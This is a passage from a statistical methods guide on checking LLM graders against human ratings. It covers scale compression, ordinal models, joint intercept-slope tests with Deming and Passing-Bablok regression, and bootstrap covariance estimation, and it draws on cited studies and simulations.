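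Rounding can have a similar effect. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding cases where a language model treats a combination of identities differently from the sum of its parts. In datasets they built to contain no such cases, rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale created some and raised the error rate of every method. Their own method, designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets, did so in 20%.

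For a safety benchmark reported in *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulated users who become increasingly attached to a chatbot. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored each reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). Their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, but in 24 planned comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations, the graders led to different conclusions in 10 and found effects in opposite directions in 7. Singh and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in how the graders use the low end of the scale. For example, suppose a chatbot pushes back when a user escalates. A grader that often gives 0s could score those replies lower than the chatbot's replies in ordinary conversations, while a grader that seldom gives 0s might not.

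A Tobit model is one way to check for ceilings. It treats a score at either end of the scale as a limit, so that a 5 means "5 or more", and estimates the line that the scores would follow without limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used it on survey answers from 1 to 5. In its second study, the treatment raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the least-squares ones, as expected if the ceiling had hidden part of the effect. The model suits scores that pile up at the ends, so it won't help with a grader that avoids them. An ordinary Tobit model also treats the human scores as exact, which brings attenuation back.

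### Graders that avoid extreme scores

Central tendency means avoiding both ends of a scale. Suppose a grader always gave a 1 to clock drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to those that deserved 5, as the language models described earlier often did, but made no other mistakes. A least-squares line through an even spread of drawings would have a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.71. A slope below 1 with an intercept above 0 is the usual sign of central tendency. But the line would predict an average score of 1.4 for drawings that deserved 1, even though the grader gave all of them a 1.

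Rewording the prompt may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues removed the clinical terms from theirs, and the compression remained.

Lack of information can produce the same pattern. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had graders rate answers to benchmark questions from 1 to 5. Without the answer key, correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap more than twice as large. A grader that can't tell whether an answer is right makes smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. Giving it the missing information would then help more than stretching its scores afterwards.

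Some graders avoid only the top of the scale, so their scores are harsh as well as compressed. Rao and Callison-Burch compared five graders with pairs of human ratings on six traits, including grammar. The combined human labels were at level 4 or 5 in 36% of cases, but no grader gave those levels to more than 9.3% of the items on any trait. Only one of 1,548 human labels was at level 1, while the graders used it between 30 and 376 times.

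In the same study, regressing one human rater's scores on the other's gave a slope of only 0.50, so a grader's uncorrected slope of 0.50 against a single human rating could be due to attenuation alone and would not indicate compression.

Sometimes a grader and a human disagree almost only at one end of the scale. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the grader's scores showed a much larger improvement than the human's. Nearly all of the difference came from the scores for the raw code, and the two largely agreed about the cleaned-up code. A straight line fitted to such scores would spread the disagreement along the whole scale.

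### Choosing a scale

Evidence on which scale works best is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, although the best scale varied between tasks. The students and models could give fractional scores, so the study compares score ranges and doesn't test coarseness.

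Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales gave slightly smaller errors. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, graders using 0–1 or 0–100 had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for graders using 1–7 or −3 to 3. Some of that difference probably comes from rounding, since even a grader with perfect judgment will typically be about a quarter of a point from a fractional human average if it can only give whole-number scores. A finer scale is a sensible default for fitting a line if the grader uses the extra values.

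A scale's numbering also affects the scores graders give. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbering of rubrics, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the scores back. Reversal lowered agreement more than an ordinary rerun did in 34 of 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. On a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 96% of the time in a rerun but only 62% after reversal.

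Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from normal and reversed numbering. This would remove a simple preference for high numbers. If a grader adds half a point to whatever number it gives, the error is +0.5 under normal numbering and −0.5 after a reversed score is converted back. Averaging would not remove central tendency, the avoidance of extreme scores, because the middle of the scale is the same in both directions. It can therefore correct part of the error in the intercept, but not a slope flattened by central tendency.

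### Checking for curvature

A plot of the residuals, which are the vertical distances from the fitted line, is the simplest check. Plotting them against the human scores is misleading, because human error makes the residuals slope downwards even when the line is correct. A better horizontal axis is the estimated true score:

estimated true score = [human score + λ × slope × (grader score − intercept)] / (1 + λ × slope²)

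If λ is right, errors in this estimate are unrelated to the residuals. For a method-of-moments line, λ should use the grader's total error variance, including item-specific disagreement. A bend is easier to see when the items are sorted into bands by estimated true score and the residuals are averaged in each band. The clock pattern above would give averages of +0.3, −0.4, −0.1, +0.1, +0.4 and −0.3 from the bottom of the scale to the top.

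Passing and Bablok's own check for linearity is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. It orders the items along the fitted line and keeps a running total that rises for each item above the line and falls for each item below. If the relationship is straight, the total stays near zero. A long run of items on one side of the line moves the total beyond the range expected by chance. Coarse scores weaken this test too, because many items tie for the same place in the order.

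Another option is to add squared and cubed human scores to an ordinary regression. The squared term detects a bend in one direction, and the cubed term detects the S-shape that floors and ceilings produce together. Error in the human ratings shrinks these terms even more than it shrinks the slope. In the running example, where the slope keeps 80% of its size, the squared term keeps 0.8² = 64% and the cubed term 0.8³ = 51% if scores are normally distributed. A non-significant result from single human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is straight. Averaging more ratings per item strengthens the check.

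### When an ordinal model should replace the line

An ordinal model uses only the order of the scores. It places each item on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the thresholds at which a rater moves from one score to the next. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a version called the many-facet Rasch model. For a harm rubric, a simplified form is

log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = item severity − rater strictness − threshold k

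where P is the probability of a score and a stricter rater is one who gives lower scores. A grader with constant bias differs from the people in strictness. If each rater also has separate thresholds, a grader with central tendency has a low first threshold, so it leaves the bottom score easily, and a high last one, so it rarely reaches the top. *LLM Judges as Raters* used this approach on its essay graders, whose correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56 despite their large differences in strictness.

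*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, and that more data won't correct it. How much this matters depends on what the evaluation reports. An average harm score already treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and a regression line fitted to the scores in points describes how the grader would distort that average. If the evaluation instead reports the share of outputs in each category, that justification for equal spacing doesn't apply.

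In the ordinal approach, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, a grader that only gives 3, 4 or 5 provides data for two thresholds instead of four, so its thresholds aren't directly comparable with those of a grader that uses the whole scale. The hidden scale also has no natural units, which makes it hard to say whether a difference is large enough to matter. However, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) presents a framework with confidence intervals and formal tests for several kinds of gap between human and automated judgments, and applies it to six graders.

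For a 0–10 rubric with few items at the ends and no visible pattern in the residuals, the Deming line is simpler and gives results in points. An ordinal model is better when the scale has about five levels or fewer and many items are scored at either end, or when the residuals bend near a decision level. It needs each rater's original ratings, because an average such as 3.67 isn't a category on the rubric.

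## Testing intercept and slope together

Even an unbiased grader rarely produces a fitted line with an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, so a study has to test whether the difference could be due to chance. Laboratories usually check separate 95% confidence intervals for the intercept and the slope. This can miss an obvious bias or reject a line that is compatible with identity. A joint test measures how far the estimated pair is from (0, 1) and accounts for how the two estimates vary together.

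### Why two separate intervals mislead

Errors in the intercept and the slope are strongly related. The fitted line passes through the point given by the average human score and the average grader score, and an error in the slope rotates the line around that point. If the average human score is 5 and the estimated slope is 0.05 too high, the intercept will be 0.25 too low. The Analytical Methods Committee (2019) of the Royal Society of Chemistry suggests picturing the lines that join individual pairs of points. The steeper lines have lower intercepts.

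Suppose a study has 100 items with an average score of 5, spread slightly more widely than in the running example. The slope has a standard error of 0.05. The fitted value at the average score has a variance of 0.015, which is the combined error variance of 1.5 divided by 100. The intercept is five points away from the average, so an error in the slope has five times its size there:

intercept variance = 0.015 + 5² × 0.05² = 0.0775

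The intercept's standard error is therefore 0.278, and most of it comes from uncertainty in the slope. The correlation between the intercept and slope estimates is −0.90. It would be about −0.99 if the true scores had a variance of only 1.

Here are two lines that such a study might produce.

| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (95% interval) | 0.30 (−0.25 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.05 to 1.15) |
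| Slope (95% interval) | 1.06 (0.96 to 1.16) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Separate tests | Passes both | Fails both |
| Grader's average when humans average 5 | 5.60 | 5.00 |
| Joint statistic (5% cut-off 5.99) | 25.4 | 5.76 |

The first grader scores 0.6 points too high on average, which is almost five standard errors. This bias doesn't show up in either interval, because chance could easily explain either an intercept of 0.30 or a slope of 1.06 alone. But chance errors in the intercept and slope nearly always have opposite signs, and here both estimates are too high.

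In the second line, the intercept and slope deviate from 0 and 1 in opposite directions, as they tend to by chance, and the grader's average is exactly right. Failing both tests therefore adds little evidence against the grader beyond failing one.

Using two tests at the 5% level also causes too many false alarms. With a correlation of −0.90, an unbiased grader would fail at least one of them about 7% of the time, compared with nearly 10% if the tests were independent. In Pioda's simulations of ordinary Deming regression, separate intervals rejected perfect agreement in 7% to 10% of studies. Testing each parameter at 2.5% (a Bonferroni correction) would prevent the excess, but it would also widen both intervals, making a bias like the first grader's even harder to detect.

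The results of separate tests also depend on how the scale is numbered. If the study relabelled its 0–10 scale as −5 to 5, the average human score would be 0 and the first line's intercept would become 0.60, with a standard error of 0.12. The first line would clearly fail the intercept test, although neither the grader nor the items had changed. The second line's intercept would become 0, so that line would pass. The joint statistic is the same under either numbering.

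### The joint statistic and its ellipse

Let a and b be the estimated intercept and slope, sₐ and s_b their standard errors, and r the correlation between the estimates. The joint statistic is

D² = [ (a/sₐ)² + ((b − 1)/s_b)² − 2r × (a/sₐ) × ((b − 1)/s_b) ] / (1 − r²)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the estimates and the point (0, 1). It measures each gap in standard errors and adjusts for the correlation between the estimates. For the first line, the gaps are 1.08 and 1.2 standard errors. D² would be 2.6 without any correlation, but with r = −0.90 it is 25.4. For the second line, the gaps are 2.16 and −2.4 standard errors, and the correlation reduces D² from 10.4 to 5.76.

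If the true line is the identity line, D² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of two squared independent standard normal variables. D² then exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of studies and 9.21 in about 1%. The p-value is e^(−D²/2), which is about 0.000003 for the first line and 0.056 for the second.

The chi-squared cut-off treats the standard errors as known. An F distribution allows for the fact that the study has to estimate them, and it raises the 5% cut-off for D² to 6.18 with 100 items, 6.49 with 40 and 7.11 with 20. Jan and Shieh (2019), in *Sample size calculations for model validation in linear regression analysis*, give the F version for ordinary regression, where it is exact if the errors are normal. Francq and Govaerts (2014), in *Hyperbolic confidence bands of errors-in-variables regression lines applied to method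 comparison studies*, propose using it for Deming regression too, so that small studies don't reject too often. They simulated comparisons with 10, 20 and 50 samples and known error variances, using several versions of the joint region. The nominal 95% regions contained the true intercept and slope in 93% to 96% of cases. (In practice the result also depends on how the study estimates the covariance, which the next section covers.)

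The confidence ellipse contains every intercept and slope pair that the joint test doesn't reject. In the example, it covers about half the area of the rectangle formed by the two separate intervals. But the ellipse is long and tilted, and it extends beyond the rectangle at two corners because it reaches 2.45 standard errors in each direction, while the separate intervals reach 1.96. For the first line, the point (0, 1) is inside the rectangle but outside the ellipse. For the second, the point is just outside the rectangle's corner but inside the ellipse.

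Francq and Govaerts show that the ellipse is equivalent to a curved band around the fitted line on an ordinary plot of the scores. With the chi-squared cut-off, the band in the example is

fitted score ± √5.99 × √[0.015 + (human score − 5)² × 0.05²]

The joint test rejects if the identity line leaves this band anywhere. At a human score of 5, the first line's band runs from 5.30 to 5.90, so it excludes the identity line. The second line's band includes the identity line at every score, including a human score of 9, where it runs from 7.95 to 9.09. The band is easier to read than the ellipse because it shows where on the scale the grader differs from the humans.

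Chemists still use the ellipse. Gad, Kelani and colleagues (2026), in *Fedorov algorithm–optimized chemometric spectrophotometry for cefepime–tazobactam microanalysis in plasma and pharmaceuticals*, drew ellipses for three ways of calculating two drugs' concentrations from overlapping light spectra. The method they preferred had the smallest ellipses, and these contained the identity point, (0, 1). An ellipse's size reflects precision and its position reflects bias, so a small ellipse far from (0, 1) would mean that the study had measured a bias precisely.

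### A test of the average plus a test of the slope

The joint test's extra power comes mostly from the difference between the two averages. Suppose we subtract the average human score from all the scores, so that 0 on the new scale is the centre of the data. The intercept is then the mean difference between grader and humans, and its error is almost unrelated to the error in the slope. The joint statistic becomes a simple sum:

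D² ≈ (mean difference)² / (variance of the fitted value at the mean) + (slope − 1)² / (slope's standard error)²

For the first line this is 0.60²/0.015 + 1.2² = 24 + 1.4, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the average. For the second line it is 0 + 2.4² = 5.76, so all of the evidence comes from the slope.

When the slope is near 1, the first term is close to the square of a paired t-statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error. A paired t-test would therefore have detected the first grader's bias without a fitted line.

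The split follows from Francq and Govaerts' formulas for the variances and covariance of the Deming estimates. It is approximate because errors that are skewed, or larger at one end of the scale, make the mean difference and the slope vary together. Both kinds of error are likely when many items have scores near one end of the rubric.

Jan and Shieh derive the same split for the power of the joint test in ordinary regression. They criticise an earlier sample-size formula that, in effect, kept only the mean-difference term and so usually understated the power. For grader B, whose mean difference is zero, that formula would give a 5% chance of rejection no matter how many items the study had.

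The Bradley-Blackwood test is a related test for paired data. Hayes, O'Brien and Kinsella (2017), in *A decomposition of the Bradley–Blackwood paired-samples omnibus test*, prove that it is exactly the sum of a test for equal means and a test for equal variances. It can't replace the joint test on a Deming line because differences in random error also affect it, as they do the slope on a Bland-Altman plot.

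The next table shows how often different tests would reject identity, using the standard errors from the example. All tests use a 5% level, which for the separate intervals means 5% each.

| True line | Separate intervals | Joint test | Mean difference only | Slope only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 7% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 points too high everywhere | 21% | 58% | 69% | 5% |
| Slope of 0.9, correct on average | 55% | 42% | 5% | 52% |

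The joint test has some power against both kinds of bias, but less than a test for only the kind that is present. If a grader compresses the scale but gets the average right, also testing for a mean difference reduces power. In the running example, detecting a slope of 0.9 with 90% power takes about 380 items with a slope test and about 450 with a joint test. In the last row, the separate intervals have slightly more power than either test, partly because they reject too often in general.

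Another option is to test the mean difference and the slope separately, each at 2.5%. Since the two are almost independent, the Bonferroni correction is only slightly conservative here. The chances of rejection in the last two rows would be 59% and 42%, almost the same as for the joint test. The separate tests would also show which kind of bias was present.

The sum can also reveal a problem with software output. In one of Caldwell's examples, a Passing-Bablok fit to 30 pairs has a joint statistic of 816. The slope is 4.3 standard errors from 1, which accounts for only about 18 of the total. To account for the remaining 800 or so, the measurements would have to differ by about 28 standard errors at the centre of the data. Yet the second measurement is lower than the first in only 20 pairs and higher in 9. The covariance estimate is probably wrong, and Caldwell describes the joint test feature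 as still experimental.

### What the simulations found

Caldwell credits Sadler with promoting the joint region for laboratory comparisons in 2010. Linnet showed that a laboratory may need more than 500 samples when the highest value is only twice the lowest. In Sadler's simulations, the joint region typically reduced that number more than 20-fold at the same ratio. The reduction remained worthwhile for all but the widest ranges. When the highest value was several thousand times the lowest, the joint test was slightly less powerful than the separate intervals, but the comparison favoured the intervals because each was tested at its own 5% level.

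A rough calculation explains the 20-fold reduction in sample size. Suppose samples are spread evenly from 10 to 20 and a new assay reads 2% too high everywhere, so the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is 1.02. At the average value of 15, the assay reads 0.3 too high. This shift contributes about 27 times as much to the joint statistic as the slope does. Even with its higher cut-off, the joint test needs only about 1/23 as many samples as a test of the slope alone.

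Pioda's simulations support the same explanation. With 40 samples, true values from 3 to 8 and ordinary Deming regression, the separate intervals had an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.085. The joint test had the same chance of detecting a slope of only 1.029, even though Pioda ran it at the stricter 1% level. Even with 250 samples, the separate intervals needed a slope of 1.034 to reach an 80% chance of detection.

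In a second experiment, Pioda kept the slope at 1 and varied the intercept. Separate intervals had an 80% chance of detecting an intercept of 0.50, and the joint test had the same chance at 0.17. In the first experiment, the joint test's threshold was a slope of 1.029. Because the average true value was 5.5, that slope raises the average by 0.16, almost as much as an intercept of 0.17 does. With 100 samples, both thresholds for the joint test shift the average by about 0.10. So in both experiments the joint test was mainly detecting a change in the average.

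*R mcrPioda-1.3.3 package*, a 2024 post about a later version of the software, describes a larger experiment that used rounded data and 1,000 simulated data sets at each of 147 slopes. The joint test again had more power than separate intervals and produced fewer false rejections when the slope was 1.

Pioda varied only one parameter at a time because simulating combinations would have taken too much computing. So neither of the 2021 experiments included a bias like grader B's, where the intercept and slope errors cancel at the average, and the large gains in power don't carry over to that kind of bias. The gains also depend on where zero falls on the scale. On a rubric numbered from −5 to 5 with an average score near 0, the separate intercept test already tests the mean difference, so most of the joint test's advantage disappears.

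### Real comparisons where the tests disagree

The Analytical Methods Committee gives a real example of each kind of conflict. In a comparison of a field test and a laboratory test for uranium in stream water, the interval for the slope just excluded 1, but the point (0, 1) was clearly inside the joint region. In a comparison of two methods for measuring dissolved oxygen, the separate intervals for the intercept and slope comfortably contained 0 and 1, but the point (0, 1) was clearly outside the joint region. The committee notes that the oxygen result shows that there is a bias but not what form it takes. Both analyses used ordinary regression, assuming that the laboratory method had much less error than the other one.

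Pioda describes a laboratory that seems to have made the wrong decision. It compared two instruments for measuring glycated haemoglobin, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar, on just 20 samples. The Passing-Bablok line had an intercept of 0.25 (interval −0.35 to 0.77) and a slope of 0.906 (0.820 to 1.000). The upper limit for the slope was exactly 1, so the laboratory accepted that the instruments agreed. The joint test rejects agreement with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

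That p-value is far too small to take literally with 20 samples. Replacing the chi-squared distribution with the F distribution raises it to about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still a clear rejection. But detecting this bias doesn't require a joint test. The second instrument read lower on 18 of the 20 samples, by 0.33 on average, and a paired t-test on Pioda's published data gives t = 5.8 (p < 0.0001).

The separate slope test missed the bias partly because it used Passing-Bablok regression. The instruments reported only one decimal place, and many of the resampled data sets used to calculate the interval gave a slope of exactly 1. M-Deming regression, Pioda's outlier-resistant version of Deming regression, gives a slope of 0.927 with an interval from 0.833 to 0.983. This interval excludes 1, so checking the intervals separately would also have rejected agreement.

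Pioda's other example seems to show the opposite conflict. It uses 108 paired measurements of creatinine, a waste product that indicates how well the kidneys work. The M-Deming line has an intercept of −0.083 (−0.169 to −0.016) and a slope of 1.069 (1.025 to 1.154), so it fails both separate tests. The two biases have opposite signs and cancel at a creatinine value of about 1.2. The joint p-value is 0.048, or 0.027 with Passing-Bablok regression. Pioda uses a 1% level for the joint test, calls the case borderline and concludes that the methods agree.

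At the 5% level, however, the joint test rejects agreement with either regression method, just as the separate intervals do. The apparent conflict comes from comparing a 5% test with a 1% test. Pioda chose 1% because the joint test rejected perfect agreement too often at a nominal 5% and had more than enough power. But with 100 samples and M-Deming regression, the nominal 5% test rejected perfect agreement in only about 6% of simulated studies. Correcting for that would raise the p-value from 0.048 to roughly 0.06, which is weak evidence of bias and little reason to declare agreement.

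## Estimating the uncertainty of intercept and slope

The joint test requires the variances of the intercept and slope and the covariance between them. Textbook formulas for these quantities usually assume independent items and normally distributed errors with constant variance. Rubric scores rarely meet these assumptions. Resampling methods instead estimate the variances and covariance by refitting the line to resampled versions of the data and measuring how the intercept and slope vary.

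### The bootstrap, step by step

1. Draw n items at random, with replacement, from the n items in the study. Keep each item's human ratings and grader scores together. With 100 items, a typical resample leaves out about 37 and includes about 26 more than once.
2. Recalculate the averages, the human error variance and (for Deming regression) λ, then refit the line. Record its intercept and slope.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
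4. Calculate the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes and their covariance.
5. Use these to compute the joint statistic, D², for the line fitted to the original data, and compare it with the cut-off.

The 10,000 recorded pairs form a long, tilted cloud, similar in shape to the confidence ellipse. Random resampling typically changes D² by about 4.5% with 1,000 resamples and about 1.4% with 10,000. Both fits have simple formulas, so running 10,000 resamples usually takes seconds.

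Pioda measures the distance to (0, 1) from the centre of the cloud, but measuring it from the original estimate is better. If a method tends to overestimate the slope in small studies, the resampled slopes overestimate it again, so the centre of the cloud is off by roughly twice as much as the original estimate.

Recalculating the error variances in step 2 matters because they are estimates too. Suppose that single human ratings have an error variance of 1 and only 20 of the 100 items have a second rating. The estimate of the human error variance is then typically off by about 32%. The standard error of grader A's method-of-moments slope is 0.073 if the analysis treats that variance as known, but about 0.108 if it accounts for the uncertainty. The Deming slope's standard error rises less, from 0.064 to about 0.069. In a study like this, each resample should draw 20 items from those with two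 ratings and 80 from those with one.

With three ratings on every item, the method-of-moments standard error rises only from 0.073 to 0.077. But recalculating takes no effort, and it avoids having to work out whether the difference matters.

### Jackknife, percentile and BCa intervals

The jackknife leaves out one item at a time and refits the line to the rest. If b₍ᵢ₎ is the slope without item i and b̄ is the average of these slopes, then

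slope variance = (n − 1)/n × Σ(b₍ᵢ₎ − b̄)²

The intercept variance has the same form, and so does the covariance, except that the product of the intercept and slope deviations replaces the squared deviation. The jackknife needs only 100 fits for a study with 100 items, and repeating it on the same data gives the same answer. According to StatsDirect's *Method Comparison Regression*, Linnet recommended the jackknife for Deming regression in 1993.

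A jackknife interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, but a bootstrap interval can extend further on one side, which suits slopes whose errors are larger in one direction. The simplest bootstrap interval is the percentile interval, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled slopes. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval adjusts those percentiles based on how many resampled slopes lie below the original estimate and whether the standard error changes with the slope. If 54% of the resampled slopes lie below the estimate and the standard error does not change with the slope, the BCa interval runs from the 3.9th to the 98.5th percentile.

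For Deming regression, the choice of interval method makes little difference in studies of reasonable size. In Pioda's simulations with 40 pairs and true values from 3 to 8, the BCa interval for the slope contained the true slope in 94.0% of studies, rising to 94.6% with 100 pairs. The later experiment in *R mcrPioda-1.3.3 package* tested whether each interval accepts slopes above 1 as readily as slopes below 1. For Deming regression on rounded data, the imbalance was 0.3% with BCa and 1.3% with the jackknife.

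Results for other statistics suggest caution with bootstrap intervals in small studies. Arawjo simulated intervals for average scores and for differences between them, found most bootstrap intervals too narrow, and advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. The SimplyAgree documentation reports similar results for the concordance correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement close to the absolute-agreement ICC. In studies with repeated measurements of 10 to 50 subjects, percentile and BCa intervals for this coefficient contained the true value only 80% to 91% of the time on average. Studentized intervals, which divide each resampled value's deviation by its own standard error, did better and contained the true value 94% of the time with 10 subjects and bell-shaped data.

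### A p-value without an ellipse

The joint test uses only the covariance, and its chi-squared or F cut-off assumes a roughly bell-shaped cloud. To avoid that assumption, we can count resamples instead. Compute D² between the original estimate and each resampled pair, and then

p = (1 + number of resampled pairs at least as far away as (0, 1)) / (1 + number of resamples)

The second line in the previous section had a D² of 5.76, which gives p = 0.056 if the cloud is bell-shaped. If the cloud had heavier tails, with 8% of the pairs at least that far out, p would be 0.08.

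Half-space depth can replace the ellipse that this version still uses to decide which pairs are far away. Each straight line through (0, 1) divides the cloud of resampled pairs in two, and the depth of (0, 1) is the smallest share of the cloud that any such line leaves on one side. Depth is near one half at the centre of the cloud and zero outside it. The p-value is the share of resampled pairs whose depth is no greater than that of (0, 1).

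With 10,000 resamples, counting can't give a p-value below 0.0001, so it never produces figures like the 2 × 10⁻³⁰ from Pioda's comparison of 20 blood samples. But if the cloud is too narrow because there are few items, a p-value from counting is too small as well. Recalculating the covariance within each resample, as the studentized interval does, should help.

### Two meanings of "robust covariance"

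Statisticians use "robust covariance" for two unrelated tools. An outlier-resistant covariance gives little or no weight to points far from the rest, and Pioda applies it to the resampled pairs in step 4. A sandwich covariance replaces the resampling and stays valid when the error variance changes along the scale.

The best-known outlier-resistant estimate is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). The determinant of a covariance is the first variance times the second, minus the squared covariance, and a smaller determinant means a smaller ellipse. In the 100-item example from the previous section it is 0.0775 × 0.0025 − 0.0125² = 0.0000375. MCD looks for the tightest group containing at least half of the points:

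1. Pick a few points at random and calculate their average and covariance.
2. Measure how far every point lies from that average, keep the closest half, and recalculate.
3. Repeat step 2 until the determinant stops shrinking.
4. Start again from many other random picks, and keep the group with the smallest determinant.
5. Enlarge its covariance, because the central half of a cloud is less spread out than the whole.

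Most programs then bring back all but the most distant points and recalculate once more. The Donoho-Stahel estimate is instead calculated by checking many directions to find the one in which each point stands out most from the median, then giving the point less weight the more it stands out.

Each point in the cloud comes from a whole resample, so removing stray points doesn't remove stray items from the data. If a grader refused to read one output and gave it 0, that item will appear in about 63% of the resamples. The line fitted to the original data is already wrong, and MCD can't correct it. MCD may also discard useful information. If the slope changes sharply whenever one influential item appears twice or more, which happens in about 26% of resamples, leaving out those resamples will understate the uncertainty.

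A sandwich covariance adds up how much each item pulls on the line. For the method-of-moments slope b, item i's pull is

uᵢ = (hᵢ − h̄) × [(gᵢ − ḡ) − b(hᵢ − h̄)] + b × Hᵢ

where Hᵢ is the variance of the item's human ratings divided by the number of ratings. With V as the estimated variance of the true scores,

slope variance ≈ 1/(nV) × Σuᵢ² × 1/(nV)

The sandwich estimator gets its name from the sum in the middle of the formula, between two identical factors. The formula uses each item's own deviation, so it doesn't assume that errors are the same size across items.

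Resampling whole items or using the jackknife gives the same protection as a sandwich formula, so a study needs only one of these methods. Pioda tested resampled Deming lines on 100 pairs with true values from 0 to 110 and errors that grew in proportion to the value. The joint test at a nominal 1% rejected perfect agreement in about 2.1% of studies, compared with 1.3% when the errors were constant. The margins of error are about 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

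None of these methods can correct a biased line. Resampling estimates how much the line would vary between studies with the same flaw. If an ordinary regression with 100 items gives grader A its attenuated slope of 0.80, the resampled slopes will cluster around 0.80, and the 95% interval will run from about 0.70 to 0.90. If the grader has item-specific disagreement and λ comes from reruns, every resample repeats the error in λ, and the Deming slopes cluster around 1.18.

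### Error rates and power in Pioda's simulations

To find out how often the joint test rejects perfect agreement, Pioda simulated 10,000 data sets whose true line was the identity line. The table gives results for 40 pairs. The narrow range runs from 3 to 8 and the wide range from 0 to 110.

| Regression | Ordinary covariance, nominal 5% | MCD, nominal 5% | MCD, nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deming, narrow range | 7.6% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
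| M-Deming, narrow range | 6.8% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| MM-Deming, narrow range | 4.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Passing-Bablok, narrow range | 5.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Weighted Deming, wide range | 9.4% | 51.4% | 45.8% |

For plain Deming regression, the type of covariance made little difference. With either type, the test rejected somewhat too often, mainly because there were only 40 pairs. With 100 pairs, the rejection rate fell to about 6%. For Passing-Bablok regression, the test's error rate was close to the nominal level with the ordinary covariance and twice as high with MCD.

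The last row shows that trimming the cloud can lead the test to reject perfect agreement half the time. The simulation replaced every value below 0.1 with 0.05, as a laboratory might for results below an instrument's detection limit. Weighted Deming regression gives such small values enormous weight, so the fitted line changes sharply depending on which of them a resample contains. MCD probably treated many of the resulting estimates as outliers, which would explain the high rejection rate.

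Something similar may have happened in Pioda's comparison of two instruments for glycated haemoglobin. With MCD, the joint statistic was about 136 for the Passing-Bablok line and 36 for the M-Deming line. The paired t-test on the same 20 samples gave t² = 33, so the M-Deming figure is plausible. The Passing-Bablok figure is probably so large because the covariance estimate was too small.

Pioda nonetheless considers an outlier-resistant covariance mandatory for coarsely rounded data, because rounding makes the cloud of resampled intercepts and slopes irregular. But the calculation can fail on such data. When both instruments reported two digits, so many Passing-Bablok resamples gave the same slope that MCD broke down. It also sometimes failed for M-Deming regression with 40 pairs. Whole-number rubric scores are even coarser, so the ordinary covariance of Deming or method-of-moments lines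 is the better default for a grader study. If the cloud has separate clumps or long tails, researchers should find out which items cause them, and calculating the p-value by counting resamples is safer than trimming them.

The power results in the previous section come from 400 data sets at each slope. With 40 narrow-range pairs, they were 1.085 for separate intervals and 1.029 for the joint test. All three covariance estimates gave 1.029, so the joint test's advantage didn't depend on which one was used. Over the wide range the advantage was smaller, with 1.038 for separate intervals and 1.027 for the joint test. Pioda fixed λ at its true value of 1 throughout, so these results don't include the extra error from estimating it.

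Pioda's advice to test at a nominal 1% is about right for Passing-Bablok regression with MCD, where the test then rejects perfect agreement 5.3% of the time. It is too strict for Deming regression, where the rate is 2.4% with 40 pairs and 1.5% with 100. Interpolating between Pioda's figures gives a D² cut-off for a 5% error rate of about 7.2 with 40 pairs and 6.4 with 100, compared with 9.21 for the nominal 1% test. The F cut-offs of 6.49 and 6.18 are slightly too low, so the test would still reject perfect agreement more than 5% of the time.

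Testing at the 1% level makes a non-significant result easier to get, and researchers validating a grader usually hope for that result, so an overly strict level isn't cautious here. A better approach is to simulate many data sets with an unbiased grader and the study's own number of items, error variances and rubric scale, run the whole procedure on each, and choose the cut-off that rejects 5% of them.

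### Several outputs per prompt, and shared raters

Drawing items one at a time assumes they are unrelated. Suppose the 100 items are five responses to each of 20 prompts. If the grader misinterprets a prompt, its scores for all five responses may be wrong in the same way. If the differences between grader and human scores have a correlation of 0.3 within prompts, the variance of the mean difference is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as for unrelated items, so the 100 items estimate the mean difference about as precisely as 45 unrelated items would. If the slope's variance grew by the same factor, the nominal 5% joint test would reject an unbiased grader about 26% of the time.

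The remedy is to resample whole prompts, drawing 20 with replacement and including all five responses each time a prompt is drawn. SimplyAgree resamples subjects this way for the concordance coefficient, counting a subject drawn twice as two subjects. The jackknife leaves out one prompt at a time, and the clustered sandwich formula adds up the pulls uᵢ within each prompt before squaring. In all three methods the effective sample size is closer to the number of prompts than to the number of responses, so a reasonable cut-off for D² is 7.11, the F-based cut-off for 20 unrelated items.

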